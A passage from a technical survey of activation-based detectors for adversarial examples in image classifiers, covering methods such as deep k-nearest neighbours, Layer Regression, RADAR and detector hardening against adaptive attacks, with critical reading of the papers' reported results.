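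LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) )⁻¹

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimated dimension of about 1.7, while four at distances 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give about 8.5. In many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension.

Ma and colleagues expect attacked inputs to have high dimension estimates because clean data of one class fill far fewer dimensions than the activation space has. An attack can push an input in any direction, which usually leaves it just outside the region its class occupies. Its neighbours then come from the regions of several classes, which together span more dimensions than any single region. In their illustration, an adversarial point and a normal one have the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same estimated density, but the dimension estimate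 is 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the normal one. The difference in estimates between attacked and clean inputs grew with depth in their networks.

To train the classifier, Ma and colleagues make two altered copies of each clean image in a batch, one attacked and one with random noise of the same size. The noisy copies count as clean, so the classifier can't succeed by flagging every perturbed image. Batches of 100 images and 20 neighbours were enough to tell attacked images from the rest. They report better detection than several earlier measures on five oblivious attacks and three datasets, and they describe the classifier as a way to study adversarial inputs more than as a finished defence.

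They also suggest that a classifier trained on a simple attack could detect more complex ones. Yun and colleagues later found much less transfer on ImageNet. Their method's AUROC against PGD was 0.98 when PGD was among the training attacks, but 0.53, barely better than guessing, when it was not. The drop for the one-step attack was smaller, from 0.99 to 0.90.

### Counting neighbours that disagree

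Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed deep k-nearest neighbours in 2018. At every layer, the method finds the k clean training images whose activations are closest to the input's. For each candidate label, it counts how many of these neighbours, across all layers, have a different label. The label's p-value is the share of images in a separate clean calibration set that have at least as many neighbours disagreeing with their true label. The highest p-value is the input's credibility, and a detector can flag inputs with low credibility.

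Suppose the method reads three layers and takes five neighbours at each. The attacked cat has four cats and a dog among its neighbours at the shallow layer, three cats and two dogs at the middle layer, and five dogs at the deep layer. Seven of the fifteen neighbours disagree with the label "dog" and eight disagree with "cat". If 2% of calibration images have seven or more disagreeing neighbours, the best p-value is 0.02, for "dog". The Mahalanobis detector treats the same image very differently because it discards the class names that this count depends on.

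No step in this procedure uses attacked images, and Mizrahi and colleagues classify it as a clean-data method. Yun and colleagues list it as needing adversarial data, but their measurements fit the clean-data classification better, since the procedure's AUROC is identical whether or not the test attack was available for training.

The method depends heavily on whether nearby activations belong to the same class. Yun and colleagues tested it against oblivious attacks. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.62 against the one-step attack and 0.51 against PGD. On ImageNet, with a different network, it did better, at 0.89 and 0.78. Shallow layers represent cats and dogs similarly, so even a clean image's neighbours in a shallow layer may be a mixture of classes. The calibration set then contains many images with high counts, so an attacked image's high count is no longer unusual.

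### Predicting deep activations from shallow ones

Layer Regression replaces the neighbour count with a prediction. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, train a small network m on clean images to predict the activations of the last hidden layer from those of earlier layers. They take a slice of the activations at each of three earlier layers and join the slices into one vector v(x). For ResNet-50 the three slices hold 8,330 numbers together. The training loss is the mean squared error,

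ℓ(x) = (1/D) ‖m(v(x)) − aₙ₋₁(x)‖²

where aₙ₋₁(x) stands for the last hidden layer's activations and D for how many there are. The same quantity is the detection score. The threshold is a chosen percentile of the errors on clean images, so setting it to the 99th percentile should give a false positive rate of about 1%.

In the numerical example, a network trained on clean images of cats and dogs would learn to predict a deep activation roughly equal to the shallow one. For the attacked cat image, it would predict 0.5 when the actual value is 9.5, giving a squared error of 81, compared with around 1 or 2 for clean images.

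Mumcu and Yilmaz argue that this should happen under any attack. An attacker has to change the output a lot while changing the input only a little. The first layer is next to the input, so its activations should stay close to the clean ones, and a stable predictor that takes them as input should predict nearly the same deep activations as before. But the attack has changed the deep activations, so the prediction is now wrong.

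The 2024 paper states as a theorem that an attack changes the last layer more than the first. The journal version, *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025), calls this a conjecture, which is more accurate. In a ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 100 and dividing the second layer's weights by 100 leaves the outputs the same but makes every change at the first layer 100 times larger. The last layer outputs probabilities, which can't change by more than 1, so the inequality could easily reverse. Mumcu and Yilmaz avoid this problem in their ResNet-50 experiment by dividing each change by the size of the activations, and the deep layer does change more under PGD.

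A larger change at the deep layer is also not quite enough for a larger prediction error. Let d be the distance the attack moves the deep activations, δ the distance it moves the prediction, and e the prediction error on the clean original. By the triangle inequality, the error on the attacked image is at least d − δ − e. It must therefore exceed the clean error whenever

d > 2e + δ

Mumcu and Yilmaz don't write out this condition, but it makes the trade-off they describe precise. Predicting from the first layer keeps δ small, but the small network then has to imitate nearly the whole classifier, so e is large. Predicting from a layer just before the target makes e small, but the attack has already changed that layer too, so δ is large. Their test on DeiT, a transformer-based image network, shows the best results in between. The figures are AUROC on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100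 classes:

| Attention layers used for prediction (of 25) | PGD | Patch-wise attack |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| 5th, 6th and 7th | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 8th, 13th and 17th | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last | 0.567 | 0.521 |

The main experiments in the 2025 version cover only oblivious attacks. They test seven attacks on three convolutional and three transformer-based networks, with an average AUROC of 0.99 on ImageNet and 0.97 on CIFAR-100. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the clean test set leaves out images that the classifier mislabels, so the results probably understate false positives. Smaller oblivious tests gave an average AUROC of 0.93 for video classifiers and 0.99 for a speech recogniser under the one-step attack.

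The paper reports two tests as adaptive attacks. The first uses AutoAttack, a standard bundle of several strong attacks, and gives an average AUROC of 0.98. But AutoAttack uses no knowledge of the detector, as Mumcu and Yilmaz acknowledge, so this test is oblivious too. The second uses a version of PGD that raises the classifier's error while lowering ℓ(x). Mumcu and Yilmaz ran it on one network, a vision transformer (ViT), with one weighting of the two objectives. To make the attack harder, they joined the slices in random order each time the detector ran. AUROC fell to between 0.78 and 0.81.

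That range covers budgets from 4 to 128 out of 255, and the results hardly vary across it. With a budget of 128, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey. The attack should therefore do far better at 128 than at 4, and its failure to do so suggests that its optimiser was failing. Random ordering may be part of the reason, but three slices have only six possible orders, and an attacker could average the gradient over all of them. An AUROC of 0.8 therefore probably reflects a weak adaptive attack rather than the detector's robustness.

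### A detector on every layer

*Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal, 2020) extends the single attached detector of Metzen and colleagues to four. It freezes a ResNet-18 and attaches an observer network after each of the classifier's four main stages. Each observer has the same structure as the part of the classifier that follows its stage, plus a final layer that outputs "clean" or "adversarial". The four observers train independently on clean and attacked images, and the system flags an input when at least two of them label it adversarial.

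The share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that each observer flagged was as follows, with the deepest observer doing best on its own against every attack:

| Observer | One-step | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 89.0% | 69.5% | 65.5% | 72.1% |
| After stage 2 | 94.4% | 78.9% | 73.0% | 84.5% |
| After stage 3 | 94.0% | 82.0% | 77.0% | 84.5% |
| After stage 4 | 95.5% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 87.9% |
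| Vote of all four | 97.5% | 85.4% | 85.0% | 94.2% |

The vote flagged at most 0.06% of clean CIFAR-10 images. All the attacks were oblivious, and Sivamani and colleagues trained a separate set of observers for each attack, then tested it on that same attack. They left detection of unfamiliar attacks to future work. For the one-step attack and PGD, they allowed a change of 0.2 per colour value. If values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this is more than six times the common budget of 8/255.

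The vote beats each individual observer, but the gain is limited because the observers tend to miss the same images. If the four missed images independently, at least two of them would catch 94.5% of the Carlini–Wagner images, calculated from their individual detection rates. The actual figure was 85.0%. The paper doesn't give false positive rates for the individual observers, which are needed for a fair comparison with the vote.

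Sivamani and colleagues argue that all four observers are needed, citing a test of pairs. They say a pair flags an image only if both observers do. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, they report that the observers after stages 1 and 4 together catch 81.3%. That is impossible under this rule, because the observer after stage 1 catches only 65.5% alone. The pair results may come from a looser rule, and they don't establish how much each layer contributes.

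### A Few Large Shifts

Yun and colleagues based their 2025 detector on the finding that most of an attack's drift arises at a few layer transitions. The detector uses one score for the hidden layers and another for the output, and neither needs attacked images.

The score for the hidden layers, recovery testing, works in the opposite direction from Layer Regression. For each of n hidden layers, a small network learns from clean images to reconstruct that layer's activations from those of the last hidden layer. Write eₖ for the squared reconstruction error at layer k. The softmax function turns the errors into shares p that add up to 1, and the score is

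RT(x) = (log n − H(p)) · log( (1/n) Σₖ eₖ )

H is entropy, which is largest when all the shares are equal. The first factor is therefore zero when the errors are the same at every layer, and grows as they concentrate in a few layers. The second factor measures the average size of the errors.

Logit-layer testing covers attacks whose effect appears mainly in the class scores, where there is no later layer to reconstruct from. The detector applies a handful of learned transformations to the image, at most six. Training on clean images adjusts the transformations so that they change the hidden activations a good deal while leaving the network's prediction almost unchanged. For each transformation g, the detector measures two things: Δz, the average squared change in activations, and Δℓ, the squared distance between the probabilities for the transformed image and a vector that gives the original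 label a probability of 1. The score is the average over transformations of

log( H(x) · Δℓ / Δz )

where H(x) is the entropy of the network's output for the original image. An attacked image that lies just past the boundary between two classes should score high, because a mild transformation can easily change its label.

The detector combines the two scores by converting each one's percentile among clean images to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution, then squaring both values and adding them. A score at the median contributes 0, and one above 97.7% of clean scores contributes about 4. Because the values are squared, an unusually low score counts as much as an unusually high one. If the two scores are independent on clean images, a threshold of about 6 gives a 5% false positive rate. One score alone can put an image over that threshold only if it is in roughly the highest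 or lowest 0.7% of clean values.

On a 110-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, the combined score detected oblivious attacks with an AUROC above 0.99 for the one-step attack, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and AutoAttack. Its AUROC was 0.96 for Square Attack, which searches at random without using gradients. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.98 for the one-step attack, above 0.99 for PGD and 0.91 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Against that last attack, each of the two scores did slightly better alone than combined.

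Concentration in a few layers, the idea behind the paper's title, contributes little to these results. When Yun and colleagues removed this factor, recovery testing's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell only from 0.964 to 0.954, whereas removing the size of the errors reduced it to 0.864. Most of the detection thus comes from a mismatch between deep activations and earlier ones, which Layer Regression also measures.

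Yun and colleagues tested their detector against an adaptive version of PGD designed to fool the classifier and lower both detection scores. With a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, their detector reached 33.70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, counting flagged attacks as failed. BEYOND, a detector that relies on a large separate network, reached 13.80%. At a smaller budget of 0.01, BEYOND did better, with 88.38% compared to 75.40% for their detector.

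In an appendix, Yun and colleagues report a stronger attack than the one that gave 33.70%. It targets only one of the two detection scores, and robust accuracy fell to about 17% whichever score the attacker chose. They read this as support for their design, because it suggests that the gradients of the two scores conflict and make a joint attack harder. But an attacker can use the simpler method, so the detector's robust accuracy is at most about 17%. The joint attack was probably not optimising well, since dropping one of its aims improved it, and a better joint attack might lower the figure further. For comparison, the best adversarially trained classifier in Bunzel's survey reached about 75% at this budget without rejecting any images.

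### Pulling Back the Curtain

U-CAN, a detector by Mizrahi and colleagues, tries to make activations from different layers easier to compare before they are combined. It leaves the classifier frozen and attaches a small block at each of 12 to 16 layers, depending on the network. Each block reduces the number of channels, averages over positions in the image, and scales the result to length 1, so each layer gives a vector with few entries that can vary only in direction.

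The blocks train on clean labelled images with a loss from face recognition, ArcFace. Every class has a learned centre, also a direction, and θⱼ is the angle between the image's vector and the centre of class j. In its usual form, the loss for an image of class y is

L = −log( exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / [ exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ over j ≠ y of exp(s·cos θⱼ) ] )

where s is a fixed scale. The margin m makes the image seem further from its own centre than it is, so training continues to pull it closer after it is already on the right side of the boundary. The result is tight groups with wide gaps between them. An attacked image should then be visible as it passes from the cat group to the dog group at some depth.

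Mizrahi and colleagues next measure how well each block separates the classes on clean validation images, and keep only the blocks from a certain depth onwards. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they keep blocks 5 to 16. This leaves out the shallowest layers, where cats and dogs are hardest to tell apart even after the extra training.

One of two existing methods, deep k-nearest neighbours or deep neural rejection, then combines the vectors. Deep neural rejection places a classifier on each chosen layer and another on top that can reject the input if the layers' outputs are inconsistent. Both methods work from clean data.

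The tests used ResNet-50, VGG-16 and a ViT, each on CIFAR-10, six classes from ImageNet, and a set of 13,751 mammal photographs in 45 classes. The oblivious attacks were PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, with budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. Results are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. If half the test images were attacked, as seems likely from the figures, flagging every image would score 66.7.

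U-CAN with deep neural rejection had the highest average score, 90.13, compared with 78.28 for deep neural rejection alone and 88.91 for the best competing method, an autoencoder that doesn't read hidden layers. The gain over deep neural rejection alone varied widely. On the ViT, deep neural rejection alone scored at most 69, and adding U-CAN raised every score to at least 92. But on the mammal photographs with ResNet-50, and on the ImageNet classes with both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, adding U-CAN lowered the score in all 18 tests. The extra blocks seem to help mainly on networks where deep neural rejection alone works poorly.

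Mizrahi and colleagues used an attack designed for deep k-nearest neighbours as their adaptive test. The attack moves an image's hidden activations towards those of clean images from the closest wrong class. U-CAN's average F1 dropped to 70.0, only slightly above what flagging every image would give. Plain deep k-nearest neighbours scored 71.2 under the same attack. The attack wasn't designed for U-CAN's own blocks or for deep neural rejection, so one that was might lower F1 further.

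### Dependence on known attacks, and cost

Training on attacked images gives a detector a direct advantage against those attacks, but the drop in the dimension estimate's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.53 shows that little of this advantage may carry over to other attacks. Detectors that train only on clean images should avoid this problem, but their published results can still depend on known attacks through choices researchers make outside the training itself.

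Layer Regression trains only on clean images, but Mumcu and Yilmaz compared sets of layers by how well they detected PGD and the patch-wise attack, and used different sets for the same network on different datasets. U-CAN selects its layers using clean images alone, but Mizrahi and colleagues picked a separate threshold for every combination of attack, budget, network and dataset, choosing the one with the highest F1. An operator can't do that without knowing which attack is coming. A threshold set in advance from clean images would give lower scores, though the paper doesn't show how much lower.

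| Detector | Attacked images in training | Main extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Yes, to weight the layers | A gradient and another pass through the network for each layer scored |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Yes | Distances to a batch of clean images at every layer |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | No | A search through stored clean activations at every layer |
| Layer Regression | No | One small network |
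| Observer networks | Yes, the attack used in testing | Four further networks |
| A Few Large Shifts | No | Several small networks, and a pass through the classifier for each transformation |
| U-CAN | No | Small blocks, then the chosen combining method |

Layer Regression takes the least computation to run of these detectors. Mumcu and Yilmaz measured 0.0004 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, compared with about 3 seconds for EPS-AD, a detector that uses an image-generating model and has similar results against oblivious attacks. By these timings, Layer Regression is about 7,500 times faster, although Mumcu and Yilmaz report 1.3 million. Yun and colleagues' detector adds 2.59 million weights to their CIFAR-10 classifier, about one and a half times the classifier's size, while BEYOND adds 20.62 million. U-CAN's blocks add about a third to the size of ResNet-50 and less than 1.2%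 to the other two networks. Observer networks are much larger, because three of the four contain their own version of the classifier's last and largest stage.

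## How is a detector trained against an attacker who knows it?

The detectors described so far learned from clean images or oblivious attacks, so their training included no attacks designed to lower the detector's score. The usual remedy is to harden the detector by applying adversarial training to it instead of to the classifier. The defender attacks the detector, trains it on the resulting images, attacks the updated detector, and repeats this many thousands of times.

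### The joint attack

Metzen and colleagues hardened their attached detector in 2017, in the same paper that introduced it. Their frozen 32-layer ResNet labelled 91.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They assumed an attacker with full access to both networks, who looks for an image that maximises

(1 − σ) · J_cls(x, y) + σ · J_det(x, 1)

J_cls is the classifier's error on the true label y, and J_det is the detector's error for the label "adversarial". The weight σ lies between 0 and 1. At σ = 0 the attack is oblivious. At σ = 1 the attacker targets only the detector and can succeed by leaving the image unchanged.

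The attack takes the sign of each gradient separately and combines the signs using the same weights:

x ← clip( x + α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇J_cls) + σ · sign(∇J_det) ] )

The clip keeps every colour value within ε of the original. Metzen and colleagues found that the attack needed a small step size α, and used 0.25 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with 1 for their oblivious version. If σ is 0.3, a colour value moves by 0.25 per step when the two signs agree, but by only 0.1 when they disagree, in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. With ε = 1 and constant signs, the value reaches the limit after 4 steps if the signs agree and after 10 if they disagree. At σ = 0.5, values for which the signs disagree don't move, and above 0.5 they move in the direction that helps to evade the detector.

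To harden the detector, Metzen and colleagues replaced the fixed set of attacked images with new attacks, generated for every batch using the detector's current weights. They attacked each image with probability 0.5. They also drew σ, which sets the balance between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, at random between 0 and 1 so that the detector would train against a range of attacks. They expected that training might oscillate, with the detector forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones, but it stabilized without careful tuning.

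The tests of both detectors used ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget, and among attacked images, counted only those the classifier got wrong. The ordinary detector's accuracy fell close to guessing at σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, while the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the attacked images correctly. The hardened detector stayed above 70% at every σ tested, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This is a large improvement, but the detector is still weak, since 70% accuracy could mean catching only 45% of attacks while flagging 5% of clean images.

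Metzen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the improvement. Hardening may reduce the number of images that fool both networks. Or those images may still exist but be scattered so irregularly that gradient-based attacks have trouble finding them, which is called gradient masking. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the test attack is the same one the detector was trained on.

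### Where to attach the detector, and which attacks to train on

Metzen and colleagues compared attachment depths only for ordinary detectors facing oblivious attacks, and found that the best depth depended on the attack. A middle layer worked best against the one-step and iterated attacks. At that depth, the network has already extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps the image's full spatial resolution. A deeper position worked best against DeepFool. An adaptive attacker would presumably change these results, since the attacker can choose which traces to suppress.

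Detectors trained on one attack varied in how well they caught others. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on the iterated attack also caught the weaker one-step attack and did fairly well on DeepFool, but a detector trained on the one-step attack did badly on the iterated one. Detectors trained on DeepFool did badly on all the other attacks. On ten ImageNet classes, with a detector attached to a VGG16 network, DeepFool was one of the best attacks to train on. A detector trained on its L∞ version was between 81% and 91% accurate on all five attacks. One trained on the L2 version of the iterated attack was 90% accurate on that attack but only 61% accurate on the L∞ version. Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

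A detector trained with a small perturbation budget usually catches larger perturbations made by the same attack, but the reverse often fails. In one exception on ImageNet, a detector trained on the L2 iterated attack with a budget of 400 (on the 0 to 255 scale) did no better than chance on that attack, while one trained with a budget of 1,200 detected the weaker attack with 78% accuracy. The small perturbations therefore left detectable traces that the first detector had not learned to detect. This suggests that a defender could start training with a large budget and reduce it gradually, which may also help in hardening.

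### The min-max objective and one round of training

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, state the defender's problem as a min-max game, like Mądry and colleagues' objective for classifiers. With clean images included, the general form is

min over φ of E[ L(g(x), 0) + max over δ of L(g(x + δ), 1) ],

where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y

Here f is the frozen classifier, g is the detector and φ is the detector's weights. L is the detector's error, where the correct output is 0 for a clean image and 1 for an attacked one. If the detector reads layer k, then g(x) = h(zₖ(x)), where zₖ(x) is the classifier's activations at that layer and training changes only h.

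The condition f(x + δ) ≠ y is essential because without it the attacker's best choice might be δ = 0, and the detector would then have to output both 0 and 1 for the same clean image. In practice, attackers don't enforce the condition exactly. They add the classifier's error to the quantity they maximise, as in the joint objective above, which doesn't guarantee that the label changes.

One round of training for an activation-based detector then goes as follows:

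1. Take a batch of clean images and hold the detector's weights fixed. The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Pass each image through the classifier. Record the class probabilities, and give the activations at layer k to the detector.
3. Compute how the joint objective changes with each colour value. The detector's part of this gradient passes back through the detector and then through the classifier's first k layers.
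4. Move each image a small step in the direction that helps the attacker, and bring it back within the budget if necessary.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of attack steps, often between 7 and 100.
6. Label the original images 0 and the attacked ones 1, and adjust the detector's weights once to reduce its error on both.
7. Discard the attacked images and start again with a new batch, because the detector has changed.

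A small problem with step 6 of Lapid and colleagues' algorithm is that it labels every attacked image as adversarial, including any that the classifier still gets right. If there are many of these, the detector learns to flag harmless noise.

A more serious limitation is that steps 2 to 5 only approximate the maximum. The attack returns an image with a high error, but another image may have a higher one. The detector therefore trains against the images that this particular optimiser finds. Classifiers have the same problem, as Mądry and colleagues showed with networks trained on one-step attacks. The optimiser's task is harder with a detector because the image must fool both the classifier and the detector.

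### When the two goals conflict

An attacker must fool both the classifier and the detector with a single perturbation. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) describe a problem with maximising a weighted sum of the two objectives. The attack may push the detector's score further below the threshold than necessary while the classifier still gives the correct label. They call this problem "perturbation waste". A different weight might fix it, but the attacker doesn't know the right weight in advance, and sometimes no single weight suits both the start and the end of the search.

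The gradients can also point in nearly opposite directions. This is plausible for a detector trained on attacked images, since it has learned to associate the changes that fool the classifier with attacks. Each step that helps change the label then raises the detector's score, and the next step undoes that change. Lapid and colleagues say the conflict arises partly because the two goals compete for the model's limited capacity, but the classifier in their method doesn't learn, so the goals compete only for the perturbation.

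Bryniarski and colleagues propose two ways of choosing each step. Let a be the gradient that helps to fool the classifier and b the gradient that helps to fool the detector, each pointing in the attacker's favour. Selective gradient descent uses only one at a time:

step = a, if the classifier does not yet output the wrong label the attacker wants; otherwise step = b

The attacker no longer has to choose a weight, and never spends perturbation on a wrong label that is already in place. But a step along b may bring back the correct label. Orthogonal gradient descent therefore removes the part of each step that affects the other goal:

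step = a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) b, if the label is not yet wrong; otherwise step = b − (a·b / ‖a‖²) a

(The paper's printed formula has the projection the other way round under the usual notation, but this version gives the right angles that its text describes.)

For an invented example with only two colour values, let a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.8, 0.6). A step along a improves the attacker's position against the classifier by 1 and worsens it against the detector by 0.8. The orthogonal step, (0.36, 0.48), gains only 0.36 against the classifier, but it is perpendicular to b, so the detector's score doesn't change. Scaled up to the same length as a, it gains 0.6. If b were exactly opposite to a, nothing would remain after the subtraction, but with 3,072 colour values there is nearly always some direction that serves one goal without hurting the other. The cancellation is exact only for very small steps,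 because both gradients change as the image changes.

### RADAR

RADAR (Robust Adversarial Detection via Adversarial Retraining), a method from Lapid and colleagues, first trains a detector for 20 epochs on clean images and images attacked with ordinary PGD. It then trains the detector for 20 more epochs, using an orthogonal attack on the current detector to generate new images for every batch. The attack budget is 16/255, twice the usual one, and each attack takes 100 steps.

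They tested six detectors, three VGG networks and three ResNets, on CIFAR-10, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on 50 classes from ImageNet. The averages over the six were as follows:

| Dataset | AUROC against plain PGD, before and after | AUROC against orthogonal attack, before and after | Orthogonal attacks that succeed at a 5% false positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
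| CIFAR-10 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.13, 0.98 | 84%, 1% |
| SVHN | 1.00, 0.99 or higher | 0.00, 0.99 | 98%, 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.00, 0.99 | 98%, 0% |

An AUROC of 0 means that the detector rated every attacked image as cleaner than every clean one. Before hardening, a detector could therefore score perfectly against PGD and still give no protection against an attacker who knew it. After hardening, the detectors did almost as well against selective attacks, which they had not been trained on. They also worked when the attacker targeted a different classifier from the one used in training, with an AUROC of 0.99 or more for most pairs of training and target classifiers.

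Each of RADAR's detectors is a separate network that takes the image as input, rather than a classifier's activations, and outputs "benign" or "adversarial". The results are therefore relevant to hardening detectors in general, but they may not carry over to a detector that reads a frozen classifier's layers. Such a detector can use only the information that those layers keep. The classifier also turns tiny changes in the image into large changes in the activations, which gives the attacker more control over the detector's input. Both differences probably make an activation-based detector more difficult to harden.

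There is also reason to doubt the figures themselves. Lapid and colleagues report that detection generally improved as the attacker's budget grew. This should not happen under a good attack, because an attacker with a large budget can submit an image found with a smaller one. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack's success rate at a 5% false positive rate reached 17% at some budgets, evidently small ones, but was at most 6% at 16/255. For at least one detector, the attack's true success rate at 16/255 must therefore be 17% or higher.

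The step size may be part of the explanation. It was 0.03, nearly half of the budget of 16/255, so an attack could cross the whole permitted range in about four steps but could not then make fine adjustments. Metzen and colleagues, who needed a small step for their joint attack, used a quarter of their budget. Lapid and colleagues also found that the attacker's error measure quickly fell to zero before the detector was hardened, but levelled off at values orders of magnitude higher afterwards. They take this as evidence of robustness, but a failing optimiser would produce the same curve. Telling the two apart would require attacks with smaller steps, many random starts, or no gradients.

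The activation-based detector in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) has gone through a similar process. *Fortify the Guardian* describes it as examining how perturbations affect the feature maps in a network's hidden layers. When an attacker refined PGD images against the trained detector for 20 iterations, the detection rate fell to 50.67%. The detector was then trained on such attacks for five more epochs and tested on a different, joint attack that maximised a weighted sum of the two errors. It caught over 98% of the attacked images at every weight below the extreme value of σ = 1. The attacks in this test were also versions of PGD, so the result may have the same weakness as RADAR's. The rate also covers attacked images only, so it isn't comparable with Metzen and colleagues' 70%, which includes mistakes on clean images.

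### A detector for each class

In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) removed the classifier from the training objective. They were responding in part to Metzen and colleagues' detector, which had by then proved much less effective against strong adaptive attacks. Their system has one detector per class, and each takes the image as input. When the classifier labels an image "dog", the system uses only the dog detector to decide whether it is a natural image of a dog.

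The detector for class k, written hₖ, minimises

E over x not in class k of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(hₖ(x + δ), 0) ] + E over x in class k of [ L(hₖ(x), 1) ]

In this formula, 1 means natural and 0 means adversarial. Only images from other classes are attacked during training. The dog detector, for example, is trained on clean images of dogs and on images of cats and trucks that PGD has altered to maximize the detector's score for dogs.

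Strictly, the attack should include only perturbations that also make the classifier output "dog", but Yin and colleagues drop this condition. The perturbations that fool the classifier are a subset of all perturbations, so the detector's worst case on them is no worse than its worst case on the full set. Dropping the condition also allows δ = 0, which would make the general objective above contradictory. It causes no problem here because the dog detector should reject an unaltered cat anyway. The attack simulated in training then has only one objective, so there are no conflicting gradients. However, the detector must also resist some perturbations that would never have fooled the classifier.

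Yin and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 detectors at 8/255 with 40-step attacks. The detectors for the first two classes had AUROCs of 0.923 and 0.955 against those attacks, and 0.920 and 0.950 against 500-step attacks. This small drop is a better sign than RADAR's plateau, since it suggests that 40 steps already came close to the worst image that PGD can find. Step size mattered here too, and the one that Mądry and colleagues had used to train their CIFAR-10 classifier did not produce robust detectors.

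Yin and colleagues had to construct a joint attack on the complete system of classifier and detectors. Their version of an earlier joint objective tended to get stuck, with the classifier's output alternating between right and wrong while the detector kept rejecting the image. They replaced it with a rule that attacks the classifier until the label changes and then attacks the detectors. This was the most effective attack they found on the complete system. Bryniarski and colleagues named the method selective gradient descent two years later.

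Against a version that uses only the ten detectors, with a threshold that accepts 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, an attacker could evade detection on every image with an average L2 perturbation of 1.5 (with colour values from 0 to 1). The figure was 1.1 for the best earlier detection method. This gain is modest, and less than the "performance guarantee" in the paper's abstract might suggest, since the evidence is a set of failed attacks rather than a proof. When the ten detectors also served as a classifier, their error under attack was similar to that of Mądry and colleagues' robust classifier. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which chose the method for re-evaluation, calls it a natural extension of that group's work.

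### A verifier trained with activation signatures

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) also start from a frozen classifier, a ResNet-18 in most experiments. They train a copy of it, the verifier, to recover the true label of images that fool the original. At test time both networks process the image, and the anomaly score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. If the classifier outputs "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9 and the system probably rejects the image. Each class has its own threshold, set to reject about 5% of clean images.

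Activations come in only during training. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 individual activations from eight late layers of the frozen classifier, choosing those that best separate clean images of the class from attacked images that the classifier assigns to it. The typical clean values of these activations form the class's signature. The training attack then looks for an image u that minimises

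L(f(u), r) − λ_v · L(g(u), y) + λ_s · G(u, r)

where r is the wrong class the attacker wants, f the classifier, g the verifier and L the error for the stated label. The first term makes the classifier output r, and the second makes the verifier lose the true label y. G measures how far u's activations are from the signature of class r, so the last term makes the image look like a normal member of the wrong class inside the network as well. The idea is to train the verifier on attacks that leave few traces in deep layers.

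The signatures did not improve detection. On CIFAR-10, the full method had an AUROC of 0.791 against an adaptive PGD attack, and the same method without signatures reached 0.832. Of the attacks that caused a misclassification, 57% got past the full version and 51% got past the simpler one. The pattern was the same on SVHN. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images. Nearly all the robustness came from training on adaptive attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed this training, AUROC fell to about 0.01 and the attacker succeeded almost every time.

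They also attacked two unhardened activation-based detectors, a logistic classifier on activations and a simplified Mahalanobis score. On CIFAR-10, these accepted 98% and 100% of the adversarial images. This is stronger evidence for hardening than for their particular verifier, because they did not harden the two detectors for comparison.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested on more varied attacks than Lapid and colleagues did. Two L∞ attacks not used in training gave almost the same AUROC on CIFAR-10 as PGD (0.791 and 0.792). All the L∞ tests used 80 steps for attack or refinement, although the verifier had trained on 7-step attacks. But against an L2 attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner, the system accepted 96% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, but 38% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

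Part of this difference may come from the attack budgets. The L2 attack could make perturbations of length up to 3.0 on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, the longest perturbation allowed in L∞ training has an L2 length of about 1.74, so the L2 attack could make much larger perturbations than the verifier was trained on. On STL-10, whose images are 96 by 96 pixels, the longest training perturbation has a length of about 5.2, well above the L2 budget. The test therefore changes the attack's strength as well as its norm.

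### More layers and more attacks

All the hardening methods above train against a single kind of attack. Rounds, Kingsland and colleagues (2020), in *Probing for Artifacts*, took a broader approach. They attached a block of probes to every activation in three ImageNet-trained networks (ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and Xception) and passed the probes' output to another network that classifies the image as adversarial or not. A compact MobileNet-v2 worked better as this classifier than a VGG design.

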